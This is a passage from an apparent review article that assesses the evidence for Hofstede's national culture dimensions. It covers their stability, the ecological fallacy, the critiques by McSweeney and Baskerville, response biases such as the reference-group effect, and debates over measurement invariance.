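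The new dimension has a clearer theme than the mixture of thrift, status and shame in the Chinese Value Survey. *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018) provides scores for 54 countries that predict educational achievement better than long-term orientation does. Minkov and Kaasa also replicated the dimension in the work data. However, East Asian students do very well on international tests, so any scale with East Asia at one end will tend to predict educational achievement. A better test would be whether the scores predict achievement among countries outside East Asia.

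Minkov and Sokolov report that national differences in corruption, road deaths, violent crime, adolescent fertility and innovation form a pattern similar to the two dimensions of the revised model. This is encouraging, but national wealth could explain much of the pattern, as with Hofstede's own list of correlations.

In Beugelsdijk and Welzel's analysis, by contrast, long-term orientation and indulgence are opposite ends of one dimension, Duty–Joy. People at the joy end report more happiness and freedom of choice and value leisure more, while those at the duty end are more likely to want children to learn thrift.

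Beugelsdijk and Welzel's evidence against a separate long-term orientation is weak, though. Hofstede and his colleagues had measured it with three World Values Survey questions, on thrift, national pride and service to others. Beugelsdijk and Welzel left out service because it had answers from only 39 countries, and national pride because it didn't fit with the other questions. Only thrift remained, and their Duty–Joy scores correlate at −0.35 with long-term orientation. Yet national pride had correlated more strongly with long-term orientation than any other question (−0.80). Since it closely tracks long-term orientation but fits none of the three factors, it may be a sign of a fourth dimension.

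The support for indulgence is partly circular. Duty–Joy correlates with indulgence at 0.92, but the Duty–Joy scale includes all three questions that define indulgence, and both sets of scores use data from the same surveys. Answers to the three questions do correlate across countries, so they measure something consistently. Researchers would need different questions and a different survey to show that this is a tendency to enjoy life freely and not just national happiness. Minkov's revised model does not include indulgence as a separate dimension.

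### Do countries keep their relative positions?

Hofstede wrote in 2001 that national cultures were "extremely stable over time". *Culture as a consequence* (Steel and Taras, 2010) reports that he expected no substantial change until at least 2100. If he meant absolute levels, he was wrong. The table gives Beugelsdijk and Welzel's results on scales from 0 to 100. The first row compares the earliest and latest surveys, usually at least 15 years apart, in 44 to 47 countries. The other two rows compare generations, holding country and income per person constant.

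| Comparison | Individualism | Joy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest survey minus earliest survey | +4 | +11 | −10 |
| Born 1980–1999 minus born 1900–1919 | +26 | +25 | −17 |
| Born 1980–1999 minus born 1920–1939 | +6 | +18 | −6 |

Much of the generational rise in individualism depends on people born before 1920, for whom only 21 countries had data. Without that generation, the rise shrinks from 26 points to 6. In the 65 countries with complete data for the other four generations, individualism peaked among people born between 1960 and 1979 and then fell slightly. The shift toward joy is steadier, with each generation scoring higher than the one before.

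Beugelsdijk and Welzel compared the same generations in 1990 and 2010 to check whether people become less individualistic as they age. The generations' scores for individualism and joy did not fall, so the averages rose mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. The comparison covered only seven to nine countries, all European except the United States.

Hofstede's defenders usually make the weaker claim that countries change together and keep their relative positions, and most of the evidence supports it. Van Hoorn, Maseland and Beugelsdijk (2015), in *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?*, compared two generations in World Values Survey data. The younger generation scored higher on individualism and indulgence and lower on power distance, but the differences between countries had changed little. In Beugelsdijk and Welzel's data, 86% to 93%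 of the variance in the generations' scores was between countries, so a generation's average score depends far more on its country than on when its members were born.

These comparisons may overstate how stable national differences are. Older and younger people in a country took the same surveys in the same translation, so a biased translation would shift both groups' answers and look like a lasting national difference.

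Wealth gives another reason to expect mostly stable positions, with some exceptions. Tang and Koveos (2008), in *A framework to update Hofstede's cultural value indices*, argue that individualism, power distance and long-term orientation change with national income, while masculinity and uncertainty avoidance depend more on stable conditions such as religion, language and climate. If so, a country's rank on the first three dimensions should change when its income rank changes. Their table ranks 48 countries by income per person in the early 1970s and the early 1990s. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from that table, is 0.95, so most countries' positions on these dimensions should have changed little. But some income ranks changed substantially. Hong Kong rose from 22nd to 7th and South Korea from 35th to 25th, while New Zealand fell from 7th to 19th.

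In *Does national culture change as countries develop?*, Tarabar (2018) found the pattern this argument predicts. In a sample of up to 72 countries, generations that came of age during faster economic growth were more individualistic and politically egalitarian. Old scores are therefore most likely to mislead for countries whose economies have grown unusually fast or slowly, including several in East Asia.

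In *BOSS blog 1*, a post on Hofstede's official website, his son Gert Jan Hofstede reads Beugelsdijk and Welzel's results as a strong indication that dimensional models of culture remain valid over the years. The two researchers warn against reading their work as an attempt to legitimize Hofstede's approach. They found that countries' positions on three new dimensions have been fairly stable since the 1980s, which doesn't establish that the IBM survey measured those positions correctly around 1970. This stability also makes some of Hofstede's scores harder to defend. If countries rarely change places, the mismatch between Hofstede's and the newer individualism scores for the United States is more likely to come from an error in the IBM data than from cultural change.

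### The evidence for each dimension

| Dimension | Evidence for | Evidence against | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Appears in all three large tests; newer measures agree closely | Hofstede's scores seem too high for English-speaking countries and too low for East Asia | Well supported, but newer scores are better |
| Power distance | Almost unrelated to individualism in the IBM data after controlling for wealth | Shares a factor with individualism in Hofstede's scores and in later surveys | Real differences, but probably part of individualism–collectivism |
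| Uncertainty avoidance | Replicated in Europe (0.81, 17 countries); scores track distrust of institutions | Anxiety and support for rules don't go together in 56 countries; failed in work data from 47 | Doubtful as a worldwide dimension; may partly measure distrust |
| Masculinity | One question about wives' obedience, in 12 countries (0.93) | Its two sets of goals correlate positively instead of negatively; most predictions fail | Not supported |
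| Long-term orientation | Similar contrasts in several surveys; the revised version replicated in work data | The original mixes unrelated themes; merges with indulgence in one analysis | Promising as flexibility–monumentalism, with new scores |
| Indulgence | Its questions go together across about 90 countries | Most support comes from the survey that produced it; absent from Minkov's revised model | Measured consistently, but not well tested with other data |

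## What does a national score say about the people of a country?

Even an accurate national score is a poor guide to any one person in that country. Most of the variation in values is between people within the same country, and questions whose answers are correlated across countries can be unrelated among individuals. Hofstede repeatedly warned against using his dimensions to describe individuals, but many researchers have done so. Some of his critics also questioned whether the scores describe national cultures at all.

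### How averages can mislead about individuals

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relation between group averages also holds among individuals. In an invented example, three people in each of three countries rate the importance of ambition and helpfulness from 1 to 9.

| Country | Each person's ratings (ambition, helpfulness) | Country averages |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) | 3, 3 |
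| B | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) | 5, 5 |
| C | (6, 8), (7, 7), (8, 6) | 7, 7 |

Ambition and helpfulness correlate at +1 across the three countries' averages but at −1 within each country, where more ambitious people always care less about helping. Inferring from the averages that ambitious people tend to be helpful would therefore be wrong for all three countries.

Among all nine people together, the correlation is 0.60. It combines the other two correlations according to how much of the variation lies between countries:

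$$r = \sqrt{B_x B_y}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_x)(1-B_y)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $B_x$ and $B_y$ are the shares of each value's variance that lie between countries. In the example both are 80%, so the result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If both were 20%, the result would be −0.6.

*The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (Brewer and Venaik, 2014) describes two classic cases. In 1939, Edward Thorndike constructed an example in which intelligence and the number of rooms per person were unrelated within each of 12 city districts but correlated at 0.9 across the district averages. In 1950, William Robinson found the same kind of gap in real American data. The percentages of Black and of illiterate residents correlated at 0.946 across nine census divisions and 0.773 across states, but being Black and being illiterate correlated at only 0.203 among individuals.

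People also use "ecological fallacy" for the simpler mistake of assuming that everyone in a group resembles the group's average. Researchers can avoid that mistake by comparing large groups instead of single people. According to Brewer and Venaik, it is still unsafe to apply Hofstede's scores to groups of individuals, because the questions behind a score don't form a dimension among individuals.

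### Do the questions go together among individuals?

Hofstede published the relevant correlations for power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and Brewer and Venaik set them side by side. The figures for individuals are medians from five occupational groups.

| Dimension | Pair of IBM questions | Among individuals | Across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Employees are not afraid; boss seen as autocratic or persuasive | −0.05 | −0.44 |
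| Power distance | Employees are not afraid; preference for a consultative boss | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Power distance | Boss seen as autocratic or persuasive; preference for a consultative boss | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Rule orientation; plans to stay with the company | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Rule orientation; stress | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Plans to stay with the company; stress | −0.11 | 0.44 |

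For both dimensions, the correlations between the questions average about zero among individuals, if a correlation counts as positive when it has the same sign as the one across countries. Adding up one employee's answers to the three power distance questions would therefore not measure anything the questions have in common.

Part of the gap between the two columns is expected, because individual answers contain a lot of noise, such as misreadings and passing moods, and averaging over many people removes most of it. If half of the variance in each answer were noise, a true correlation of 0.58 would appear as 0.29 among individuals. But noise cannot explain why the two pairs involving stress correlate positively across countries and have correlations of zero or less among individuals.

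The evidence from GLOBE, the survey of managers in 62 societies, is less clear. Its four questions on how far a society avoids uncertainty load on a common factor at 0.70 to 0.93 across societies and 0.37 to 0.58 within them, which corresponds to a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.89 across societies and 0.50 within them. An alpha of 0.50 suggests that individuals' answers share a weak common theme, although Brewer and Venaik conclude that GLOBE's dimensions do not exist among individuals. The theme is not a personal value, because the managers were describing what people in "this society" are like. A manager who thinks that most people in their society lead highly structured lives may personally dislike structure.

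Brewer and Venaik also criticize five articles from leading business journals. One compared chief executives' pay in 23 countries with Hofstede's scores, and explained a link between pay and individualism by claiming that people in individualistic countries put their own needs ahead of the group's. The link across countries may be real, but Hofstede's scores are not evidence for that explanation. Brewer and Venaik looked for articles that clearly made the mistake, so their five examples don't show how common it is.

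Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, think researchers have become too afraid of the ecological fallacy. They accept Hofstede's warning about his own data but object to forbidding every inference from groups to individuals. They cite a review which found that individual and group analyses usually give similar results, and a reanalysis that attributed Robinson's result to a badly specified model. On this view, researchers should check whether individual and group results match for the questions they are using.

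Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, ran such a check on the Schwartz Value Survey, using data sets from 53 and 66 countries. They mapped how the values relate among individuals and across country averages, then aligned the two maps as closely as possible. The maps were substantially similar, but not enough to count as the same structure. Part of the mismatch arose because the limited number of countries makes the country map less certain, and part because particular values changed position between the maps.

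The split between individuals and countries in the IBM data therefore doesn't hold for values in general. It probably depends heavily on how the questions were chosen. Hofstede kept questions because they correlated across countries, whereas Schwartz started from a theory about which goals conflict within a person. Even when the maps for individuals and countries are similar, a country's average can be a poor predictor of one citizen's values, because the similarity only means that the same values go together at both levels.

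### Scales for individuals

Hofstede wrote in 2001 that "cultures are not king-size individuals". He argued that a culture can produce different and even conflicting reactions in its members. In 2011, he and Minkov called his dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals".

Researchers who want individual scores have therefore written new questions. A well-known example is CVSCALE, which Boonghee Yoo, Naveen Donthu and Tomasz Lenartowicz published in 2011. It has 26 statements for five of Hofstede's dimensions, and respondents say how far they agree with each. One power distance statement is that people in higher positions should make most decisions without consulting those below them.

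Such a scale can be reliable among individuals because researchers can select statements whose answers correlate among individuals. But sharing a name with Hofstede's national index doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing. Brewer and Venaik illustrate this with the word "participative". Freedom House, which rates political freedom, judges whether a country's political system is participative by asking, for example, whether opposition parties can win power. GLOBE judges whether managers are participative by asking whether they are bossy, dictatorial or unwilling to delegate. A country with free elections could still have many dictatorial managers.

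In the same way, a high CVSCALE score for power distance shows that a person approves of hierarchy. It doesn't show that this person is typical of a country with a high published score. Averaging CVSCALE scores by country also won't necessarily reproduce Hofstede's ranking.

### How much of the variation is between countries?

In 1980, Hofstede reported that country of residence accounted for 4.2% of the variance in answers to the IBM questions. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang later reanalyzed his data and put the share at 1% to 7%, depending on the question. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) reported higher figures from 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or similar ones. In those studies, 16% to 21% of the variance in the four original dimensions was between countries, and the rest was within them.

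These percentages are not directly comparable. Hofstede's 4.2% is based on the answers of individual employees. In the meta-analysis, each case was the average of a sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, and averaging removed most of the differences between individuals. The 79% to 84% "within countries" is variation between samples from the same country. Among individuals, the share within countries is almost certainly larger.

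Some of that variation between samples from the same country is measurement error rather than cultural difference. The samples came from different decades and used several questionnaires. For some dimensions, up to 79% of the samples used versions of the Values Survey Module, whose scales are inconsistent.

Suppose that one country's average is a standard deviation above the mean of all countries and another's is a standard deviation below it. If values are normally distributed, the share of variance between countries determines how well nationality predicts a person's values:

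| Share of variance between countries | Correlation between a person's value and the national average | Chance that a random person from the higher country scores above one from the lower |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 0.20 | 62% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 76% |

A coin toss would give 50%. The first row somewhat understates the share of variation between countries because it includes the noise in single answers. If half of the variation within countries were noise, removing it would raise the share between countries from 4.2% to about 8%. Even then, nationality would be a weak clue to a person's values. This also matters when someone tells a language model to answer as a typical Dane or Thai.

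A small share between countries does not make national averages imprecise. If a share *B* of the variance lies between countries and each sample has *n* people, the reliability of the averages is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{nB}{1+(n-1)B}$$

When *B* is 4.2%, a country's average answer to one question has a reliability of 0.47 with 20 respondents per country, 0.69 with 50 and 0.95 with 400. A large survey can therefore rank countries accurately on a question even if the ranking is nearly useless for predicting one person's answer.

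Taras and colleagues argue that groupings such as occupation capture culture better than countries do. Seven broad occupational categories, from workers to top managers, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Occupation also explained more of the variance in individualism than country did. They suggest that the work values of a Manhattan lawyer may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

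The case for occupation is weaker on masculinity, where occupation explained 12.8% of the variance and country explained 18.5%. Taras and colleagues still prefer occupation here because its *F*-statistic is higher (18.3 against 6.2). But *F* tends to be higher when a few categories explain the variation than when 32 countries do, so the higher *F* shows that occupation explains more variance per category, not that it predicts values better.

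Their comparison with national conditions is also hard to interpret. Corruption, for example, explained close to half of the variance in uncertainty avoidance, far more than country did. But all samples from the same country and period have the same corruption rating, so grouping samples by corruption largely means grouping countries. Corruption can explain more than country only if values changed over time, if the corruption data cover different samples, or if the country categories were too coarse. The last is plausible because the 32 categories included merged regions such as the Arab countries and most of Africa.

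The results for wealth are easier to interpret because Taras and colleagues measured it for both people and countries. They used a statistical model to find groups with similar values, and the best solution for individualism had four groups. These differed mainly in the respondents' social class and in national income, and richer people were more individualistic.

### McSweeney on IBM and national culture

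The management scholar Brendan McSweeney attacked Hofstede's method in 2002, in an article subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". Part of the attack was about the use of a single company. Hofstede's reasoning amounts to a subtraction:

$$(\text{IBM} + \text{job} + \text{nation A}) - (\text{IBM} + \text{job} + \text{nation B}) = \text{nation A} - \text{nation B}$$

McSweeney objected that comparing IBM employees across countries rules out the effects of company culture and occupation only if IBM had the same culture in every subsidiary and the same job meant the same thing everywhere. He also argued that the employees could represent their nations only if everyone in a nation shared the same culture, or if IBM's staff happened to match the national average.

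In *Dimensions do not exist* (2002), Hofstede answered that he had measured differences between nations, and that any equivalent samples would do for this purpose. He added that a study of 20 organizational units in Denmark and the Netherlands had found large differences in practices but only small ones in values. If this is true in general, differences in company culture between IBM's subsidiaries should have had little effect on the value scores, but two small European countries are a narrow basis for a general claim.

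Hofstede's better evidence came from people outside IBM. At the business school in Lausanne, 362 managers from about 30 countries and many organizations all answered his questions in English. The main national differences reappeared, so neither IBM nor the translations can have produced all of them. Hofstede also listed six large replications with other groups, including airline pilots, consumers and civil servants, but he acknowledged that "different replications confirm different dimensions".

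This part of the exchange established that the IBM survey had picked up some national differences that also exist outside IBM, but not that every dimension is real. If a dimension appears in one replication and not in the next, the success of the other dimensions does not explain why. Subtracting one country's score from another's also gives a misleading result if IBM's staff were less typical of one country than of the other, even if their jobs were well matched.

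McSweeney also pointed to small samples. In Pakistan, for example, 37 employees answered in the first round and 70 in the second. By the formula above, 107 respondents give a reliability of about 0.82 for a single question, so chance is a smaller problem here than who the respondents were. Chance was a serious problem for the seven Arab countries, which averaged only about 20 respondents each, so Hofstede left them out of the 1980 book and later pooled them into one region.

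In his reply, Hofstede did not defend the sample sizes but complained that McSweeney dwelt on the details of the IBM data and ignored the evidence that validated the scores. In 1980 that evidence already included some 90 significant correlations with other data. The correlations count against the scores being mostly noise, but they support the scores as a whole, not each country's score. The scores of a few badly measured countries could be far off without much effect on a correlation across 40 countries.

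Hofstede's answer on uniform national cultures was more of a concession. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" on the board for new students, because he saw culture and its dimensions as constructs that researchers should drop if they stop explaining behavior. He said that economic, political or institutional factors often explain more, and that a correlation with his scores does not show causation. These claims don't require everyone in a country to share the same values, so McSweeney's objection is much weaker against them, but it remains as strong against anyone who claims that a nation's culture produced a particular event.

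McSweeney responded in *The Essentials of Scholarship* (2002), and the journal then declared the exchange closed. Neither side had withdrawn its main claim.

### Baskerville on nations and cultures

In *Hofstede never studied culture* (2003), the accounting scholar Rachel Baskerville objected that Hofstede had equated nations with cultures and had tried, as an outside observer, to capture culture in numbers. She also suspected that his indices reflected social and economic differences.

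Hofstede replied briefly to her in *What is culture?* (2003). He had already responded to the first two points in his dispute with McSweeney, where he wrote that surveys should not be the only way to study cultural differences. He also agreed there that nations are not the best units, but thought them better than nothing because they are "usually the only kind of units available for comparison".

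Whether Hofstede studied culture depends largely on how culture is defined, and more data could not settle which definition to use. If culture is the meanings and customs that an anthropologist learns by living in a community, a questionnaire about bosses and working conditions captures very little of it. If it is whatever makes the average answers of one population differ from those of another, Hofstede did study it.

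Baskerville's suspicion about economic differences is partly right. Individualism and power distance closely follow national wealth, though masculinity does not.

Hofstede and Baskerville disagreed less about the facts on nations than about whether the available data were good enough to use. Many national borders were never meant to enclose one culture. Taras and colleagues point out that Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Some of Hofstede's units cover several countries. The IBM results give Egypt and the United Arab Emirates the same individualism score because both belong to his Arab region, although he noted that among the Arab students in Sharjah, Egyptians were relatively individualistic and Emiratis relatively collectivist.

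## Do people in different countries use the same questions and scales in the same way?

People in different countries often use the same questions and scales differently. Some people rate almost everything as important, and many judge themselves by comparison with those around them. A question that reflects a trait well in one country may also reflect it poorly in another. These differences badly distort some comparisons between countries but barely affect others, so researchers disagree about which differences they must rule out first.

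### Ranking or rating

Rokeach's rankings and the ratings that Schwartz and Hofstede used each create their own kind of error. In this invented example, people in three countries care equally about freedom:

| Freedom, equality, obedience | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True importance | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 6, 2 | 5, 4, 2 |
| Ratings (people in C add a point to everything) | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 6, 2 | 6, 5, 3 |
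| Ranks (1 = most important) | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Freedom gets its highest rating in country C, but only because people there use higher numbers in general. Ranking the values removes the effect of that habit, but it makes freedom look less important in country B, where people rank it second because they care even more about equality.

Researchers can remove the habit from ratings by subtracting each person's average rating. Freedom then scores 1.33 in both A and C, which is correct, but only 0.67 in B, because the high rating for equality raises B's average. Corrected ratings therefore have the same weakness as ranks. The IBM scores for individualism and masculinity also have this weakness, because Hofstede measured the importance of each work goal relative to the others.

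Because each person's ranks have a fixed sum, ranking also creates negative correlations between values. If *k* values have equal variance, the correlations between them must average

$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This correlation is only −0.06 for Rokeach's lists of 18 values, but −0.50 for a list of three. Ordinary factor analysis doesn't account for this built-in dependence.

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ranking and rating using an experiment in the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. According to their working paper, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, interviewers asked about 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. Two randomly chosen groups picked the three most and three least desirable qualities, then the single most and least desirable of these. A third group rated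 each quality on a five-point scale. The 973 parents who answered put the qualities in nearly the same average order in both formats (a rank correlation of 0.97).

However, the two formats gave different results for how the qualities were related. In the rankings, self-direction (good judgment, curiosity) was the opposite of conformity (obedience, good manners). In the ratings, these were two separate factors with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly. Alwin and Krosnick suspected that some parents rated everything highly. But the ranking format also exaggerates the opposition, because it forces parents to make trade-offs.

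To compare the formats fairly, Alwin and Krosnick calculated the contrast between self-direction and conformity from both the rankings and the ratings. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variance in this contrast when parents ranked the qualities and 27% when they rated them. Alwin and Krosnick saw this difference as a reason to keep using rankings, although their one-factor model of the rankings did not fit well.

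Other studies favor ratings. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) reported "evidence for the superior validity of ratings". In earlier research on Rokeach's own values, reviewed in the working paper, rankings were slightly more stable over time but ratings were somewhat better at predicting other things. Neither format is clearly better. The American experiment is also weak evidence about comparisons between countries, because a habit of rating everything highly can raise a whole country's averages without changing the order of its values.

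People in different countries use rating scales differently. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) examined personality ratings from the United States and Japan and found that halo bias, a tendency to describe oneself favorably on every trait, strongly affected the American answers. After correction for this bias, the Japanese were more conscientious, extraverted and open to experience than the Americans, and less neurotic and less agreeable. The correction uses a statistical model to separate bias from personality, so it could also remove some real differences if people in one country do have more of the desirable traits.

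### Comparing oneself with compatriots

In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) argue that people rate how independent or modest they are by comparing themselves with others in their own country, so their answers can put people from different countries in the wrong order. (A Likert scale offers answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) They call this the reference-group effect. The same could happen if a survey asked men whether they were tall. A man of 175 cm might say yes in a country where the average is 173 cm, while a man of 180 cm might say no where the average is 183 cm.

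A simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose a country's true average on a trait is *M*, and people there subtract a share *w* of that average when they judge themselves. The average of their answers is then

$$(1-w)M$$

All differences between countries shrink by half if *w* is 0.5 and disappear if *w* is 1. Comparison with compatriots can easily reverse the order of two individuals, as with the two men, but it reverses the order of two national averages only if people overcorrect (*w* above 1).

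In 1997 Kaiping Peng, Richard Nisbett and Nancy Wong suggested that national averages could also be reversed if people value what they lack. They compared Chinese and American value ratings with predictions by experts on the two cultures, and the ratings explained almost none of the variation in the predictions. For example, Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value choosing their own goals, while Americans were more likely to value humility. Heine and colleagues report that answers about the same values in concrete scenarios did match the experts' predictions.

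Heine and colleagues first reviewed 76 published comparisons between East Asians and North Americans. In 42 of them, the North Americans were more individualistic or the East Asians more collectivistic, as most cultural psychologists would expect. Chance alone would produce 38. The researchers then showed 23 statements from a common questionnaire on independence and interdependence to 14 academics who specialized in Japan but were not psychologists. For every statement, most of the academics expected Japanese and North Americans to differ in the same direction as cultural psychologists would. For their experiments, the researchers used the 16 statements on which almost all the academics agreed.

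In one experiment, 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada rated themselves three times. In one version the statements mentioned no comparison, and in the other two they began "Compared to most Japanese" or "Compared to most North Americans". The table gives the average scores:

| Comparison | Independence: Canadians | Independence: Japanese | Interdependence: Canadians | Interdependence: Japanese |
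|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| With the other country | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| With their own country | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 |

Canadians rated themselves as more independent than Japanese did, and Japanese rated themselves as more interdependent, when each group compared themselves with people in the other country. When they compared themselves with people in their own country, the difference in independence nearly vanished and the difference in interdependence reversed. The comparison group can therefore change the answers a lot. But this experiment doesn't show which group people have in mind when nobody mentions one, and asking them to compare themselves with "most Japanese" encourages them to rely on stereotypes.

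Heine and colleagues tried to avoid stereotypes by reusing answers from earlier studies that hadn't mentioned any comparison. They reasoned that people living in the same country probably compare themselves with similar others, so they looked at differences between European-Canadians and Asian-Canadians, and between Japanese who had spent time in a Western country and those who hadn't. The last column below is the independence gap minus the interdependence gap. Subtracting also cancels out any general tendency to agree with statements.

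| Groups compared | Gap in independence | Gap in interdependence | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| European-Canadians minus Asian-Canadians | 0.23 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| Japanese with Western experience minus other Japanese | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| All Canadians minus all Japanese | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The gaps within each country went in the expected direction, but the combined gap between the countries was close to zero. Heine and colleagues concluded that different comparison groups had hidden the national difference.

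This overstates what their data show, because about 42% of the Canadians in this analysis were Asian-Canadians. The published averages give a combined gap of 0.40 between European-Canadians and Japanese who had no Western experience, so the national difference did not disappear. It was still suspiciously small, because these two groups should differ more than European-Canadians and Asian-Canadians, who live in the same country. The data are more consistent with a reference-group effect that shrinks national differences than with one that erases them.

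*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research* (2024) challenges the idea that people rate themselves only in comparison with their compatriots. If they did, average self-rated social status would be about the same in rich and poor countries. But in two large international surveys, people in richer countries rated themselves higher, and the correlation with national wealth was strong. The paper concludes that a label such as "upper class" means the same thing everywhere.

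This is good evidence that *w* is below 1 for social status. But it doesn't show that *w* is 0, because halving every country's average would leave the correlation with wealth unchanged. The result may not extend to values, because people probably know more about whether their country is rich than about whether their compatriots are unusually modest.

By contrast, *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us* found that countries' average self-ratings of conscientiousness did not correlate with behavioral and demographic indicators of the trait, while common perceptions of each nation's character correlated strongly with them. But those perceptions may be partly based on the same visible behavior as the indicators, so they are not a fully independent standard.

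Heine and colleagues suggest that Hofstede's individualism ranking may not have had this problem because IBM employees everywhere compared their jobs with the same management style, IBM's. This is speculative, and it wouldn't apply to new samples without a common employer. More practically, they recommend answer options that mean the same thing to everyone, such as "at least twice a day". Hofstede's question about fear of contradicting the boss doesn't have such options, because its scale from "never" to "always" gives no actual frequencies.

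### Testing for measurement invariance

Researchers can test statistically for some of these problems. The usual model treats person *p*'s answer to question *i* in country *g* as

$$x_{pi} = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\eta_p + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

Here $\eta_p$ is the person's level of the trait. The loading $\lambda_{ig}$ is how much the answer rises with the trait, the intercept $\tau_{ig}$ is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is everything else that affects the answer. Measurement invariance has three levels, and each adds a condition to the one above it:

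| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | The general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other things within each country |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The countries' averages |

Suppose people in two countries have the same average trait level of 3. In one country, a question has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 1, so the average answer is 4. If a translation makes the question sound more extreme in the other country and lowers the intercept to 0.5, the average answer there is 3.5. If instead the intercept stays at 1 but people there interpret the question differently and the loading is 0.5, the average is 2.5. In both cases, a researcher comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that the countries differ in the trait.

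Scales often fail these tests. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that Alemán and Woods tested value scales from the World Values Survey in 2016 and warned that the scales lack the configural and metric invariance needed for comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense* (2016), the sociologist Maksim Rudnev recalls trying a similar test on the self-expression axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, but there was so much non-invariance that his models never produced a solution. Wightman and colleagues note that the short version of Schwartz's questionnaire in the European Social Survey reaches metric invariance in some studies. Comparing averages, however, requires scalar invariance.

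Individuals' answers to the questions in Hofstede's power distance scale are so weakly correlated that the scale could hardly pass even the configural test. Anyone who accepts his country-level dimensions must therefore accept that a scale can be useful without being invariant among individuals.

Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, defended this position in their reply to Alemán and Woods. They argue that researchers should judge a scale by how well it predicts facts outside the survey, not by the correlations between its questions. Their example is emancipative values, an index of support for freedom of choice and equal opportunities. They report that its components can be unrelated among individuals even when the country averages correlate strongly and meaningfully with other national characteristics.

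Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, added a statistical argument, that scales with fixed end points can fail the tests simply because countries have very different averages. This is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. If a share $p_1$ of people answer yes to one question and a smaller share $p_2$ answer yes to another, the correlation between the answers cannot exceed

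$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}}$$

The correlation between two yes-or-no questions can reach 1 in a country where half the people answer yes to each. It cannot exceed 0.29 in a country where 98% answer yes to one and 80% to the other, even if people in both countries understand the questions in the same way. A test could then detect non-invariance that has nothing to do with culture or translation.

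Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered answer categories can deal with this problem because they estimate the correlation between people's underlying leanings rather than between their recorded answers. That should work in principle, but if 98% of a sample of 1,000 answer yes, only 20 people answer no, so the estimate will be imprecise.

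Welzel and colleagues treat value scales like an index of living standards, which researchers construct from components such as income and schooling that need not be correlated. A thermometer reading, by contrast, reflects a temperature that exists independently of the thermometer, and two good thermometers should agree. Meuleman and colleagues also object that treating value scales like an index needs a better theoretical justification than Welzel and colleagues give, and that it makes a scale harder to validate.

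Their most important objection is that correlations with outside facts can't establish that scores are comparable, because those correlations are only meaningful if the scores are already comparable. Suppose half of the variance in a country score comes from the real trait, which is unrelated to national wealth, and half from a response habit that correlates with wealth at 0.80. The score will then correlate with wealth at 0.80 × √0.5, or about 0.57, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the scale works. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* uses a simulation to show how this kind of bias strengthens correlations between countries.

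Welzel's team responded in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. The proof supports their claim that a failed invariance test doesn't show that people understood the questions differently. But it can't show that people understood the questions the same way, so Meuleman and colleagues' objection still stands. Correlations with outside measures are more convincing when a response habit is unlikely to explain them, for example if they hold among countries with similar wealth and languages.

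*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance tests are rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. A commentary on it, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance shouldn't be a strict requirement for such comparisons but questions whether correlations with outside indices are enough to replace it.

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, takes the middle position that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary, and that it does not guarantee that scores are comparable. A scale can pass an invariance test and still give misleading scores because of the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against their compatriots. If this shifts a country's answers to all questions in proportion to their loadings, the data look exactly as they would if the country had a different level of the trait, and no invariance test can tell the two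 cases apart.

### Values or practices?

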